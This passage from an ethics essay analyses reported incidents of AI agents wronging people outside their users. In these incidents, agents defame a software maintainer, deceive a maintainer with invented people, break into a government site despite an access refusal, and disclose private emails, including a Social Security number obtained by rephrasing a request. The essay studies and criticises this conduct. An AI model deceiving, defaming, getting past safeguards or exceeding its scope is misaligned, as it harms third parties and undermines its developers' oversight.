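| Affected | Harm | Consent | Shared ends | Rational endorsement | Boundaries and power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh | Unclear: some readers believed the post, others came to admire him | Yes: he had no say in the attack | Yes: he wanted to keep the task for beginners | Yes, at least for the invented details | Hardly: he kept his power to decide |
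| Maintainer in AISI's test | Barely: it cost him some time | Yes: he could not refuse a deception | Yes: he wanted to keep harmful code out | Yes | Hardly: he kept his power to decide |
| Services Australia | Yes: it had to investigate | Yes: the agent got round a refusal | Depends on how we describe the end | Yes | Yes, if its computers are within its boundary |
| People who had written to Ash | None reported | Yes, unless joining the study counts as consent | May not apply, since the agent needed only their emails | Yes | Only if the boundary includes their letters |

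Services Australia publishes statistics so that people can find out how the government spends money on health. It could therefore share the agent's end if that end is to learn about health spending, but not if it is to obtain information the agency had decided to withhold. We can apply the consent test without choosing between these descriptions, because a restriction on access is a refusal made in advance, and the agent got past this one. The agent's purpose can't be what was wrong with the break-in, since a student who emails the agency to ask for the same figures has the same purpose and does nothing wrong.

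The break-in arguably wronged particular people even though an agency isn't a moral patient, because the agency holds its files on behalf of the public and its staff have to deal with the consequences. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive of the country's "extreme concern". This is roughly what Darwall means by holding someone accountable, except that Albanese did it on behalf of other people, most of whom had lost nothing.

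Shambaugh's case is difficult because harm is judged on balance. He spent hours responding to the post, and about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. The technology site Ars Technica then published an article with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. But he also received much support, and Actuarial Review, a magazine for actuaries, covered him in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*. If his reputation is now better than it would have been without the attack, the counterfactual account may imply that the attack benefited him. He would still have a complaint, just as you would if someone slandered you and the publicity got you a better job.

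The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator made the apology conditional on harm, but an apology for wronging someone should not depend on whether they ended up worse off.

### Targets who refused

Neither maintainer gave in, but on Kerstein's definition the agents can still have used them, because using someone doesn't depend on succeeding. A mugger, for example, uses his victim even if she escapes with her purse.

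The tests of consent therefore still apply. The maintainer in AISI's test could refuse the code, and did, but he could not refuse to discuss it with invented people unless he realised they were invented. If he realised this immediately, he can still resent the attempt to deceive him, like the receptionist who recognises the agent's lie.

Shambaugh knew that he was dealing with an AI agent and knew what it wanted. He could refuse its code, but he could not refuse to be the subject of its post. The agent's treatment of him passes O'Neill's test if it is described as trying to make him accept the code, because he was able to refuse, but fails if it is described as attacking him publicly. The second description seems right. Similarly, the woman who escapes the mugger was able to refuse to hand over her purse, but she had no choice about having a gun pointed at her.

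Under the boundary criterion, little was wrong in either case. The messages reached both maintainers in the ordinary way, and both kept making their own decisions. This is a weakness of the criterion, because resisting pressure takes effort, and some people would have given in.

Measuring only the harm that occurred has the same problem, because it gives the agent credit for other people's caution. Shambaugh says he was unusually well prepared, because he recognised at once that he was not dealing with an obsessive human who might come to his house, had already removed his personal details from data brokers, and had time to write a reply the same day. AISI likewise says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

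Richens and colleagues' *expected* harm is better here because it accounts for the risk. In AISI's case, it should also include harm to the software project's users. They would have suffered most if the maintainer had approved the code, and they had no part in his exchange with the agent.

### People who may never find out

The people who had written to Ash were probably mostly researchers connected with the study, and they could read about the episode afterwards. Outside a study, people might never learn that a stranger had read their emails.

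Ash may not have used the people whose emails it disclosed, since it needed their emails but did not need them to do anything. If using someone's data is not the same as using the person, tests that cover only the use of people don't apply. Singh's requirement of consent is more helpful, at least in its narrower form, which covers only acts that might infringe someone's authority. People who email someone accept that the recipient may show the email to a colleague, but not that the recipient's software may show it to anyone who claims to need it urgently. The mailbox's owner has an even clearer complaint, since the owner was entitled to decide who could read it.

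Critch's measure of leakage doesn't detect the disclosure, because the senders' thoughts left their minds in the normal way when they wrote the emails. To count the disclosure as a violation, we have to include the emails a person sends within that person's boundary, and then explain why the recipient is sometimes allowed to show them to others.

When the affected person doesn't know what happened, there is also the question of whether to tell them. If a stranger's agent has read your emails and done nothing with them, finding out will worry you, so on the counterfactual account telling you may harm you. An agent that cared only about harm would therefore have a reason to keep quiet. Rational endorsement supports telling you, because people have good reason to reject a rule that lets whoever reads their emails decide whether they hear about it. Until they know, they can't ask what the agent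 took, protect themselves or complain.

Albanese's objection to OpenAI's delay is of this kind. Nobody has shown that the 84 days made the damage worse, but the government could not investigate during that time because it didn't know what had happened. It eventually found out because OpenAI told it. Most people can't count on being told, because public documents about agents rarely provide for notifying outsiders, as Shi and DiFranzo found.

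### An attack that contains true statements

MJ Rathbun's post mixed inventions with facts. Shambaugh did close the request because an AI agent had made it, and the post drew on his real record of contributions. The false parts are easy to judge, and so is the email Ash sent in a later experiment by Shapira and colleagues. A researcher posing as Ash's owner got it to send all its contacts an accusation against a man called Haman Harasha. The name is that of the villain in the biblical Book of Esther, so the message presumably defamed nobody real, but no real person would have had sufficient reason to accept such treatment.

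Suppose instead that MJ Rathbun had published only accurate statements about how Shambaugh handled the request. This could still have hurt his reputation, he would not have agreed to it, and he could not have shared the aim of getting the code accepted. On these three criteria the accurate post looks almost as bad as the real one, but so does an honest restaurant review that the owner would rather nobody read. Requiring consent would give everyone a veto over criticism of their public conduct, and Kerstein's version of the end-sharing test would condemn a fair critic much as it condemns a tennis player.

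Rational endorsement handles this better. Maintainers of public software make decisions that affect many people, and they have reason to accept a rule that allows accurate criticism of those decisions, since they sometimes need to criticise others. They have much less reason to accept a rule that also allows critics to guess at their motives or search for personal details to use against them, even if those details are true. Shambaugh asks what would have happened if the agent had found something he wanted to hide. An agent that threatened to reveal a maintainer's affair unless he accepted its code would be telling the truth, but the threat would be worse than most of the lies in the actual post.

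A human must spend hours writing an attack like this one, which protects most people, but an agent can write it in minutes. Readers still need a long time to check each claim. Someone could therefore accept a rule that lets human critics write anything legal but reject it for agents that can write about thousands of people at once. This argument depends on the number of attacks, so it is weaker against a single accurate post.

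### What the developers require of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic calls its document a constitution, and it published a new version in January 2026. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in December 2025. Several rules in these versions protect people who are not users, and most of them correspond to one of the criteria:

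- **Consent:** Anthropic's model Claude should almost never lie to anyone it deals with, and it should not deceive third parties on a user's behalf.
- **Harm:** Both companies want their models to avoid serious harm to other people. In weighing a risk, Claude should also consider whether it falls only on people who have agreed to it.
- **Rational endorsement:** Claude should act in ways that a wide variety of people could reasonably accept.
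- **Boundaries:** The Model Spec restricts what a model may reveal about people's private lives. It also tells agents to stay within an agreed scope, which covers side effects and when to stop and ask. Anthropic has similar rules about privacy and about staying within what Claude is authorised to do.

None of these rules requires the other person to be able to share the agent's goal, and negotiation shows why this is sensible. If Claude is buying a used car for someone, it may try to get a low price, which the seller doesn't want, and it need not look after the seller's interests. But it may not invent a cheaper offer from another dealer. The Model Spec's honesty rules are mainly about not misleading the user, so they protect the seller less directly.

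Anthropic's rules forbid what Mythos 5 did to the maintainer. The constitution also says that Claude should report that it cannot complete a task rather than get round a safeguard, and should be careful about concluding that a situation isn't real. It is debatable whether the constitution applied, because it covers generally available Claude models and AISI tested a configuration that isn't generally available. But the filters AISI had switched off are separate from the model's training. AISI had also relied on that training, since it had thought it unnecessary to tell the agent not to deceive people. The episode is evidence that a developer can state the right rule and still fail to produce a model that reliably follows it.

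In the Medicare case, OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend". A request to look up figures does not normally include permission to break into a government website, so the agent went beyond any reasonable scope. However, an agent's scope depends on what its user wants. It protected Services Australia only if the user would have objected to a break-in, and a reckless user might not have. A rule based on the agency's own refusal would protect it whatever the user wanted.

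Neither document clearly governs the other two episodes. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, a model that neither company made, and MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies. An owner can also add instructions that conflict with the developer's. Under MJ Rathbun's personality file, the agent was not allowed to leak private information or be an "asshole", but everything else was "fair game".

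Honesty alone would not necessarily have protected the people who had written to Ash, because Ash could hand over their emails without deceiving anybody. They also needed a privacy rule and an agent that could tell when it applied. Another agent in the same study, Jarvis, refused to give a researcher a Social Security number contained in an email, but when he asked for the whole email instead, it sent him the text with the number included.
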